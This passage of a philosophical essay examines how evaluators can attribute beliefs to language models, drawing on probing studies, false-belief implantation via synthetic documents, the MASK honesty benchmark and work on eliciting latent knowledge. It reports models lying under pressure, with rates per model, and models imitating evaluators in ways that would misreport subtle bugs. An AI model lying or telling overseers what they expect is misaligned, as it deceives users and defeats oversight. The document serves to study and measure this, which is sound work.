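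An evaluator who reports a model's belief is in this second position. Some reports don't try to capture how the subject thinks of something. In an example from *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999), a speaker points at Leonard Cohen's raincoat and says that Pierre believes that this is blue, without implying that Pierre would pick it out in that way. But a report meant to give the model's own way of thinking is true only if the model has the concepts that the evaluator reuses. Frege's account similarly requires the model to grasp the thought that the that-clause refers to. The evaluator may have little reason to doubt that the model shares the concepts expressed by "Paris" and "France". But when a doctor writes that a model believes a patient has kidney disease, the doctor reuses a concept that comes from medical training and from treating patients, which the model may not share.

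## Choosing the that-clause when the model's concepts may differ from ours

The dog in Malcolm's story barks up the oak because the cat seemed to go up it, though the cat is in the maple. We can report that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, or that the cat is in that tree. We could even use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* and say that the dog believes a small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard. Davidson could find no fact that made one of these the correct translation of what the dog thinks. Someone might conclude that the dog has no belief, or only that several reports of its belief are equally good.

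According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson only wanted to weaken our confidence in particular reports of what a creature thinks. Some philosophers take him to have argued that if we can't establish what a creature thinks, it doesn't think. That would be a bad argument, and Davidson said it was not his.

Some of these reports are better than others. "The dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree" suggests that the age of trees makes some difference to the dog, and it doesn't. "The dog believes that the cat is in that tree" suggests only that the dog will keep barking at this trunk and ignore the others. If two wordings lead us to expect the same behaviour in every situation, we can use either, just as we can give a distance in miles or kilometres, and having this choice does not show that there is no belief to report.

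Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a harder case, in which any word we could use for the animal's belief seems to imply too much. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone and digs at the spot. He recognises ordinary bones but knows nothing about where they come from, would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and could never learn how a real bone differs from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. We would not say a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones. But the only plausible explanation we have for Fido's digging is that he wants something and believes it is there. Stich thinks both arguments are strong and that the question of whether animals have beliefs is moot.

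Several philosophers have proposed testing what an animal can tell apart, and then stipulating that the words in our reports about it mark only those distinctions. If Fido treats anything chewable that smells of meat the same way, "bone" in reports about Fido can mean "chewable thing that smells of meat". This policy is sensible for language models too, and easier to carry out, since an evaluator can try thousands of cases on a model in an afternoon. The main risk is that people who haven't seen the stipulation will read "bone" in its ordinary sense.

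### Why the content comes before the test

Evaluators have to decide which belief they are testing for before they test, because the belief's content determines which answers count as mistakes. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, imagine Hal, who thinks that "prime" applies to numbers that are one less than a cube. Hal correctly works out that 26 = 3³ − 1 and says that 26 is prime. An examiner who overlooks what Hal means by "prime" will conclude that he is bad at arithmetic. We can truly say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is PRIME," if the first "prime" has Hal's meaning and the second has ours.

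The examiner might also fail to notice anything odd. Hal will call 7 prime because it is one less than a cube (2³ − 1), and everyone will agree that 7 is prime. The examiner could reveal the difference by asking about 5, which is prime but not one less than a cube, or 63, which is one less than a cube but not prime.

Researchers can also mislabel a state when they look inside a network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that to train a probe for a statement, researchers need to know whether it is true in each example. He describes a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and trained a probe to read from its activations whether there was a black piece on the square e4. Suppose it had been Black's turn in every position they used. The probe would then have worked just as well if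 the network registered only whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The researchers would have labelled that state "black piece on e4", but the probe would have given the wrong colour on White's turns.

Still, people can share a concept while understanding it very differently. The chemist John Dalton believed that atoms are indivisible, and we disagree with him. Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, argues that we could not really disagree unless Dalton's concept of an atom were the same as ours. By this standard, a model that thinks kidney disease is always painful may have the doctor's concept and be wrong about the disease.

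We can distinguish Dalton's situation from Hal's by how each would respond to correction. If someone had shown Dalton a split atom, he would presumably have said that he had been wrong about atoms. Hal will stop calling 26 prime if someone shows him a dictionary, but he will keep all his beliefs about the number.

### Naming things in the evaluator's own terms

Philosophers call a report *de dicto* if it aims to capture how the subject thinks of something, and *de re* if it only identifies what the belief is about. A *de dicto* report is more informative because it helps us predict which descriptions the subject will recognise and which inferences it will draw, but it is false if the subject lacks the concepts used in the report.

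David Armstrong held that our reports of animals' beliefs are *de re*. On his view, when we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has one concept that picks out the man we call his master, another that picks out what we call the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". The report can be true even if we have no idea what the dog's concepts are like.

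Stich objects that ordinary English doesn't work this way. Suppose Jones believes the head of department will audit his class, and the people who will audit it happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes the head of department has seen a giant panda born in captivity. So a *de re* report lets us replace one name of a thing with another, but not one description of what the thing is like or does with another that happens to fit the same things. Armstrong needs both kinds of replacement, because Fido's concept of being buried is as doubtful as his concept of a bone.

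Stich admits that Armstrong could introduce a new verb that allows both. But Armstrong also assumes that the dog's belief has an exact content, which animal psychologists might discover after generations of work. Stich thinks that our difficulty comes from how we assign contents to beliefs, and that no amount of animal psychology would remove it.

Davidson thought that even *de re* reports attribute too much to animals, because nothing can have a belief about a cat without countless other true beliefs about cats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this principle seems to imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. Davidson's objection is also weaker against language models than against dogs, because models can produce any number of true statements about cats.

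*De re* reports have another drawback that matters when evaluators compare a model with a person. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this may believe that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Verdejo points out that this person also believes that Hesperus is Hesperus and isn't disagreeing with themselves, although the two beliefs contradict each other if we consider only which planet they are about. So if we know only which disease a model's belief is about, we can't conclude that the model disagrees with a doctor who says the opposite.

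### Reporting a concept one would not use

Redeployment assumes that evaluators describe a model's belief with concepts they use themselves. But a model may sort things in a way that the evaluator would never adopt. McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, explains how a person can report a belief they couldn't hold themselves.

McCullagh's example is "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. According to Brandom and the philosopher Paul Boghossian, having this concept involves inferring that anyone German is Boche and that anyone Boche is cruel. Timothy Williamson objected that he understands the word perfectly well but accepts neither inference. McCullagh reconciles these views by distinguishing two uses of a concept. Someone who thinks "Klaus is a Boche" uses it to describe Klaus, and must accept the inferences. Someone who thinks "Gerald believes that Klaus is a Boche"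 uses it only to specify what Gerald thinks, and need not accept the inferences about Germans. But McCullagh tentatively suggests that they must accept inferences about Gerald, such as from "Gerald believes that Klaus is a Boche" to "Gerald believes that Klaus is cruel".

Suppose a model trained on hospital records puts patients with failing kidneys in the same category as healthy people who once stayed on a kidney ward. Doctors wouldn't use this category to treat anyone, but an evaluator could call it "renal-record" and report, "The model believes that this patient is renal-record." To do so, the evaluator would have to find out what leads the model to put patients in the category and what it then infers about them, both of which can be tested. This report is more accurate than "The model believes that this patient has kidney disease", but readers need an explanation of "renal-record" to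 understand it.

McCullagh's distinction doesn't help in the opposite case, when the evaluator has a concept that the model lacks. Gerald's critics can understand "Boche" without using it directly, but that gives us no reason to think that a model has every concept its evaluators use to describe it.

### Adding what the ascriber knows

We sometimes report people as believing things they have never considered. In an example from *Revisionist reporting* (Blumberg and Lederman 2020), a tennis expert called Pete believes that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Ann's aunt wants to persuade Ann's father to pay for lessons, and tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." Her report sounds fine, although in an obvious sense Pete has no beliefs about Ann.

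Blumberg and Lederman propose that the aunt is giving, in shorthand, roughly what Pete would believe if he were in the conversation and knew what they know. In slightly simplified form, their rule is:

> "S believes that P" is true in a context if P follows from S's beliefs once we revise them with the true answer to the question that matters in that context.

Here the question is whether Ann is six. Under the rule, we revise Pete's beliefs rather than just add to them, because he might think that a boy called Jonny is the only six-year-old in the world. Adding that Ann is six would then produce a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that Ann is an extraterrestrial. The rule must also exclude whatever follows from the aunt's information alone, so she can't say, "Pete believes Ann is six."

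Tancredi and Sharvit go further and argue that a that-clause never simply states one of the subject's internal beliefs. For them, a belief report is true if the ascriber can infer its content from something the subject believes, using the ascriber's own beliefs if necessary, but not from the ascriber's beliefs alone. Suppose Mary writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. We can say she believes 2 + 2 = 7, which follows from her two answers. We can also say she believes 2 + 2 = 5, which follows from her first answer and our knowledge that 1 + 4 = 5. But we can't say she believes some truth about imaginary numbers, which she has never heard of, because nothing she believes helps us infer it.

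Reports like the aunt's help us decide what advice to take from an expert, but they can mislead us about whether a model has lied. Suppose an assistant believes that Ann must avoid penicillin and recommends some tablets to her, not knowing that they contain it. A doctor who knows the ingredients might say, "Even the assistant believes that Ann should avoid these tablets." On either account the doctor's report can be true, yet the assistant wasn't lying when it recommended them. Under Blumberg and Lederman's rule, a report can be true even when the subject's own view is the opposite. If Pete thought that only six-year-olds could learn in ten lessons, and that Ann was five, the aunt could still say that he believes Ann can learn. An evaluator testing for deception should therefore state that a report leaves out anything the evaluator knows but the model doesn't.

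Blumberg and Lederman also warn against treating these reports as an easy answer to whether a subject must represent its own beliefs. Pete believes that Ann can learn, and he plausibly doesn't believe that he believes it. But they say this shows only how we use the word "believes", not whether the state in Pete's mind that makes the report true could exist without his having a belief about it.

### Categories made for AI systems

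Chalmers suggests that researchers could develop categories to fit the systems they study, instead of looking for the best English word. He calls the states in these categories generalised propositional attitudes. They would include states like beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, but researchers could redefine each category as they learned more.

One of his reasons is that "belief" and "desire" are vague everyday terms that may be too crude to explain what an AI system does. Another is that some states have contents that no sentence captures well. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate, although it isn't built like a sentence. He also wants to avoid the dispute about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and people can accept this without thinking it believes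 or wants anything.

The aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for continuously recording a system's most important attitudes. A log of a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it is 80 per cent confident that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and that it has therefore adopted that move as a goal. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Some entries might need new notation if neither our language nor the system's could express them.

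The proposal postpones the question of what a state must do to count as a belief, but the person keeping the log still has to choose which contents to attribute. Chalmers recognises this problem with water, which a system may be unable to represent without the right connection to actual water. He suggests that the person could usually write "the clear liquid around here" instead, with little loss.

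### Three reports of one experiment

In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered GPT-J, a language model much weaker than today's. As Chalmers describes it, they found the part of the network that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained that part to produce "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. An evaluator could report this in at least three ways:

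(A) The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

(B) The Eiffel Tower is something that the model believes to be in Rome.

(C) The model believes that Ann's class is going to Rome.

Report (A) is strongest if the evaluator means it to capture the model's own way of thinking. Someone who thinks of the Eiffel Tower as a tower in Rome should be able to get from the city to the tower as well as from the tower to the city. But when the altered model was given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". This is good evidence that (A) is too strong, though not conclusive, because people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction. A fairer test would be to ask the model whether the Eiffel Tower is one of the sights of Rome, since it wouldn't have to produce the name itself. If it answered no, (A) would be very hard to defend.

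Report (B) names the tower in the evaluator's terms and leaves open how the model thinks of it. It is compatible with the model's failure to recall the tower when asked about Rome, and with its answering differently when a question describes the tower without naming it. But (B) still implies that the model takes the tower to be *in Rome*, so the model should treat the tower as it treats other things there. For example, it should answer "the Tiber" when asked which river is nearest to the Eiffel Tower. If it consistently answered "the Seine" and advised visitors to practise their French, (B) would be too strong as well, and the retraining would have done little more than attach the word "Rome" to the tower's name.

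The person who makes report (C) knows that Ann's class has booked a trip to the Eiffel Tower, but the model has no information about Ann. On Blumberg and Lederman's account, (C) implies that if we told the model about the booking, it would conclude that the class was going to Rome. The travel advice suggests that it would. If the model said instead that the class was going to Paris, (C) would be too strong. On Tancredi and Sharvit's account, (C) could still be true in that case, as long as the model believes that the tower is in Rome, because the truth of (C) depends on what the ascriber can infer. An evaluator who wants to use (C) to predict what the model will do should therefore adopt Blumberg and Lederman's sense.

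A log of the kind Chalmers proposes could be more precise than any of these reports. It might have a category for information that a system can use in only one direction, with an entry showing that the model retrieves Rome when given the Eiffel Tower but not the reverse.

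## Testing for a belief without asking the model about itself

Meng and colleagues asked their altered GPT-J questions about the Eiffel Tower without asking it about itself. Its answers were still evidence of what it believed, just as we can tell without asking her that a friend thinks the shop is open when she sets off with a shopping bag.

An evaluator can ask a model "Is Paris in France?" or "Do you believe that Paris is in France?" The answer to the second question is harder to interpret because the question also mentions the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model answering such a question probably won't consult any internal record of its beliefs, since it only has to give an answer that suits its training. Researchers have since run introspection experiments to test whether models can do better, but an evaluator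 doesn't need their results to gather evidence for report (1), "The model believes that Paris is in France".

### What counts as evidence on each theory of belief

Some philosophers think that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. This person will say so if asked, won't wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. The same person might make exceptions, such as praising a sensitive friend's new dungarees or wearing a pair to put off a suitor. On this theory, having a belief, like being an extravert, is just a matter of having the right pattern of dispositions, whatever goes on inside to produce it.

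Some of these dispositions are to have conscious experiences, so Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best. To avoid settling whether models are conscious, he introduces the term "belief*" for the rest of the pattern. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently says P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P;
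- it often says things that fit P when P is relevant to another subject;
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- it draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing;
- it keeps doing all this until it meets evidence against P.

An evaluator can test all these conditions by asking about Paris, about France, and about what follows from Paris being in France, because none of them is about the model's view of its own beliefs.

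In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models met the conditions only for widely known facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, told him that the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table is iron, then listed the elements and concluded that it is cobalt. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that more recent models meet the conditions for a wider range of facts.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses interpretationism, the view of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, provided its behaviour is complex enough. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because what someone does depends on both. If an agent has to arrange a trip to Paris and looks up French railway timetables, we can explain this by saying that it wants to arrange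 the trip and believes Paris is in France. On this theory, an evaluator tests whether a model believes a proposition P by giving it a goal and checking whether its choices would achieve that goal if P were true.

Games are useful for testing a model's beliefs because they have clear goals. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein found such results suggestive but not decisive.

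Interpretationism doesn't by itself require believers to represent their own beliefs. Davidson thought believers must have the concept of belief, but he needed a separate argument about mistakes to reach that conclusion.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe P is to have an internal state that represents P and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This gives researchers a reason to look inside the network. In the Othello study, the probes misidentified the contents of a square only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe could in principle recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, even if the network never did. Researchers can check this by editing the activations as if a white square were black and seeing whether the network chooses moves that suit the changed board.

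Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use the information. Using it must enable the system to behave reliably in relation to the thing, and the state itself must help cause the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, but for someone who only uses it to find their way, it represents only the streets. Yetman says that a system need not have introspective access to its representations, but takes no position on whether a model's representations are beliefs.

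Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that for a representation to be a belief, it must also have truth as its standard of correctness. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my belief is defective, whereas imagining the same thing isn't defective just because it's false. When developers train a network only to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help with prediction, so a false state that predicts well isn't defective. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states. So (1) might be false of the network after its first stage of training but true of the finished assistant.

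This standard comes from the training, so the model doesn't have to know about it. I am less sure that the argument rules out beliefs in the earlier network. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and true beliefs were presumably useful mainly because they helped with that. If truth can still be the standard for our beliefs, it isn't clear why it can't be the standard for a network's states that help to predict text by being true.

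### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Economists sometimes measure what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. We can't pay a language model, and it might not care about money if we could. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore recommends looking for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. It proposes four conditions for counting such a state as belief-like, each of which the state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

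**Accuracy.** A probe that reads the state should usually classify statements correctly on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success best. Researchers need settled facts to test accuracy, so they can't use statements such as "Humans have free will". Even with settled facts, a probe can score well by detecting something else, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online.

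**Coherence.** The readings should fit together. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, the probe should also find the belief that the dog is to the left of the cup. If the readings are degrees of confidence, they should obey the laws of probability, including

confidence in P + confidence in not-P = 1.

Without knowing the right answers, researchers can test whether a model's confidence levels are coherent. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough to show that a state is a belief, though, because a state that recorded what is true in the Superman stories could also be coherent.

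**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the model's internal state should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Researchers test this by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein say this condition is mainly practical. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would in some sense have beliefs, but we couldn't read them in new cases.

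For an internal state to count as a belief, the model must use it to decide what to write. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. Researchers could shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and ask again. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. For most beliefs the test is harder to design, because what a model does also depends on its goals. A model trying to deceive us, for example, benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but may use them to write something different.

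A state that marks a statement as true doesn't have to be a thought about a thought, because the model doesn't have to represent the mark. The state plays the same part as Sperber's data-base, in which a representation counts as a belief because of how the mind uses it. So none of the conditions requires the model to represent its own beliefs.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested an influential probe design by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained their versions on the activations of LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested the probes on a subject left out of the training. On scientific facts, a probe reading the model's last layer was right 82.6 per cent of the time.

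Next they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, since about half the statements were true. They then trained new probes, adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. This raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6 per cent for the last layer, and to 60.1 per cent for the best of the three layers they tried.

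A probe that detected truth would have reversed its output when "not" was added to a sentence. One that ignored "not" would have been right only about 17 per cent of the time, because it would have got wrong nearly everything it had previously got right. The accuracy of the actual probes fell between these two cases. They had apparently learned to detect something that goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found that another method, which trained probes to give coherent outputs instead of correct ones, was also unreliable.

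These results counted against the probes but not against the view that models have beliefs. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein later cited, included negated statements and altered the activations to test whether the model used the information that probes detect. They found that the direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities could differ between affirmative and negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein took this as weak evidence against uniformity, the idea that a model represents truth in the same way across different kinds of statements.

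### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also give a model a new belief and test how widely the model applies it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, another model from Meta. They put the claim in the model's instructions, edited particular facts in the network, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

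Slocum and colleagues then gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the truth. Models that had read the documents usually applied the false claim, except when it was absurd, and so did models that had it in their instructions. Editing particular facts in a model mostly failed to have this effect.

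When another model challenged the claim in a four-turn debate, the instructed models often gave it up, whereas the models trained on the documents usually defended it. Qwen3-32B, another document-trained model, rarely rejected the claims even when Slocum and colleagues gave it up to 1,200 tokens to think critically about them.

The most absurd claims produced mixed results. The model trained on documents about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find errors in a text. It would be more accurate for an evaluator to report both behaviors than to say simply that the model believes the law.

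One test did refer to the model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Taken literally, this requires the model to tell its beliefs apart from its training. But the prompt also told it to use common sense and first principles, so it could comply by thinking about ovens rather than about its own beliefs. The models that had read the documents barely changed their answers, while the instructed models changed theirs a lot. The debate gave a similar result without mentioning what the model really believed, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this test.

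Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that the probes worked on other sets of simple statements. After either the documents or the instructions, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. Yet the instructed models often abandoned the claim under pressure, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model's belief in it is shallow.

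In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible, including every invented event dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it. The invented documents used to implant the claims contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. The researchers suspect that the probes picked up on such differences, so the result doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims the probes caught.

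### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says when it has a reason to mislead with what it says when it doesn't. Each of its more than 1,500 test cases pairs a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, with a task that gives the model a reason to deny it, such as writing a press statement.

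To find out what the model believes, the testers ask about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For a yes-or-no proposition, they also ask two indirect questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the neutral answer as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record no belief. They count it as a lie if the model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure. An honest mistake doesn't count, because the model gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure.

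Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but lied more often. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues took as support for attributing beliefs to them. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic scoring 86.4 per cent of the time.

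These scores don't depend on anything the model says about itself. In a separate check, Ren and colleagues did ask GPT-4o, after it had answered and without pressuring it, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 per cent of the cases in which it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. But GPT-4o could have reread its earlier answer and compared it with the facts, as it could with anyone else's answer, so this agreement is not good evidence that it had access to its own beliefs.

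The testers don't always ask the model what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a kind of MASK case in which the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. The testers assume that the model believes the facts in its instructions. This is usually reasonable when the model has no other information about the subject, such as a company's sales. It would be less reasonable if the instructions contradicted something the model had learned in training, because Slocum and colleagues found that models easily abandoned such claims when they came only from instructions.

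### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model believes the proposition P, that the Danube flows through Vienna. The numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator trains a probe on statements about rivers and cities, and the probe correctly classifies 184 of 200 new ones. It gives P, "The Danube flows through Vienna", a score of 0.9 and gives the negation of P a score of 0.3. The evaluator then asks the model about P in 20 wordings, and 18 of the answers agree with P. The model's choices also fit P in 36 of 40 practical tasks, such as planning a river cruise. Finally, the evaluator alters the representation that the probe reads, shifting it towards "false", and repeats the tasks. The model's choices now fit P in 33 tasks, only three fewer than before.

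| Condition | Invented result | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 184 of 200 statements classified correctly | Yes, for rivers and cities |
| Coherence | 0.9 for P and 0.3 for not-P | Yes for yes-or-no belief, but not for degrees of confidence |
| Uniformity | No other subjects tried | Unknown |
| Use | 3 of 40 choices changed | Not shown |

The scores for P and not-P are 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If they were degrees of confidence, the first would imply that the model is 90 per cent confident of P, and the second that it is 70 per cent confident of P. The evaluator therefore shouldn't report either figure. But if any score above 0.5 counts as belief, the two scores are consistent, because the model believes P and doesn't believe not-P.

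It is less clear why so few choices changed. The shift may have been too small, the model may also store the information elsewhere, or the probe may read something the model doesn't use. The evaluator could try larger shifts in the same direction and compare them with equally large shifts in a random direction, to check that the larger shifts don't change choices just by disrupting the model.

The 18 answers and 36 choices are evidence about the model's behaviour, not about the state the probe reads. On Schwitzgebel's theory, they count directly towards belief*, and would do so even without a probe. The evaluator could reasonably write: "The model believes that the Danube flows through Vienna, in the sense that it answers and plans accordingly. We have not identified the internal state responsible." The evaluator would be wrong to write that the probe had found the model's belief, or to rely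 on it to catch the model lying about rivers.

### Unstable answers, role-play and contact with the world

Two of the 20 answers in the example went against P, but a model need not pass every time to have the belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive words as tokens rather than letters, so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's.

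This reply works for occasional failures with an identifiable cause, but not for a model whose answers about the Danube changed with every rewording of the question. Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have stable beliefs but say different things to please different users. The second suggestion needs independent support, such as evidence from inside the network. Otherwise, any inconsistent answer could be explained as a lie, and nothing the model said would count against its having a belief.

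Another objection is that the model is only playing a character who believes that Paris is in France. Some sceptics also argue that we needn't mention beliefs because the model is just predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to this second argument that one explanation makes another unnecessary only if the two compete, and that a person's action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Their reply also helps with the first objection. Role-play and belief needn't compete, because a network that plays a well-informed travel agent still has to get its information about France from somewhere.

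An evaluator can test whether a belief is limited to one character by having the model play others. Suppose it plays a travel agent, a pirate and a liar. If what each one says depends on Paris being in France, with the liar using that fact to send travellers the wrong way, the belief doesn't belong to just one character. The vending-machine assistant's claim to be wearing a navy blue blazer would probably fail this test.

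Some critics argue that a model can't have beliefs about Paris because it has only read about it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a critic who says a mental state requires a certain history or a body must show both that the requirement is real and that models fail to meet it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that cats cause people to write about cats, so a model that learns from this writing has an indirect causal connection to cats.

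I think these replies are enough for report (1). Most people who believe that Vladivostok is in Russia have never been there and rely entirely on what others have said, written or drawn. The objection is more serious for reports about how something tastes or feels, because we may doubt that the model has the concept.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs to models if we make clear that we mean belief in an undemanding sense, such as having an internal state with the right content and the right effects. They are more cautious about attributing consciousness to them.

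### Can developers train a model to report its beliefs?

Evaluators' work would be easier if developers could train models to always give answers that match their beliefs. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and it matters most when a model knows things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can't guarantee such answers if the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour.

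Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer tells it after each answer whether it was right. The engineer never makes a mistake during training. The model could learn to say whether the program is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Both policies would always be marked right, so the feedback can't favour either. They give different answers only later, when a program contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

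In this proof, an answer is honest if it is the one that the model's own picture of the world makes most probable. If *Y* is the thing in question and *o* is what the model observes, the answer *y* is honest when

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every other possible answer *y′*.

The model needs a picture of the world that yields these probabilities, but it doesn't need to represent them as its own.

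The proof assumes that the feedback follows the evaluator's best guess, which is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any one model over others that perform perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, training may produce a model that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

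The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training could still produce an honest model. It also doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to give feedback. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way. If the model's concepts differ from ours, as with Hal and "prime", it is harder even to say what an honest answer would be.

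The result matters for tests such as MASK, which treat a model's neutral answer as its belief. An imitator would pass the consistency checks, but its answers would reflect what it expects people to think. It would give the same answer about the location of Paris either way, so that answer can't show whether the model is reporting the world or our opinion of it. If the question is about a subtle bug in a program, the answer could be the opposite of what the model believes. An evaluator who suspects this can ask the model to build something with the program. If the model calls the program correct but works around the bug without mentioning it, its work is better evidence of its beliefs than its answer is.

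## Reports of beliefs about the model itself or about other minds

A model could pass every test of whether it believes that the Danube flows through Vienna without having any beliefs about itself or other minds. Reports (2), "The model believes that it is being tested", and (3), "The model believes that the user believes that P", therefore need further evidence. Evaluators who say that a model tried to deceive a user also rely on something like (3).

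### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack and tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

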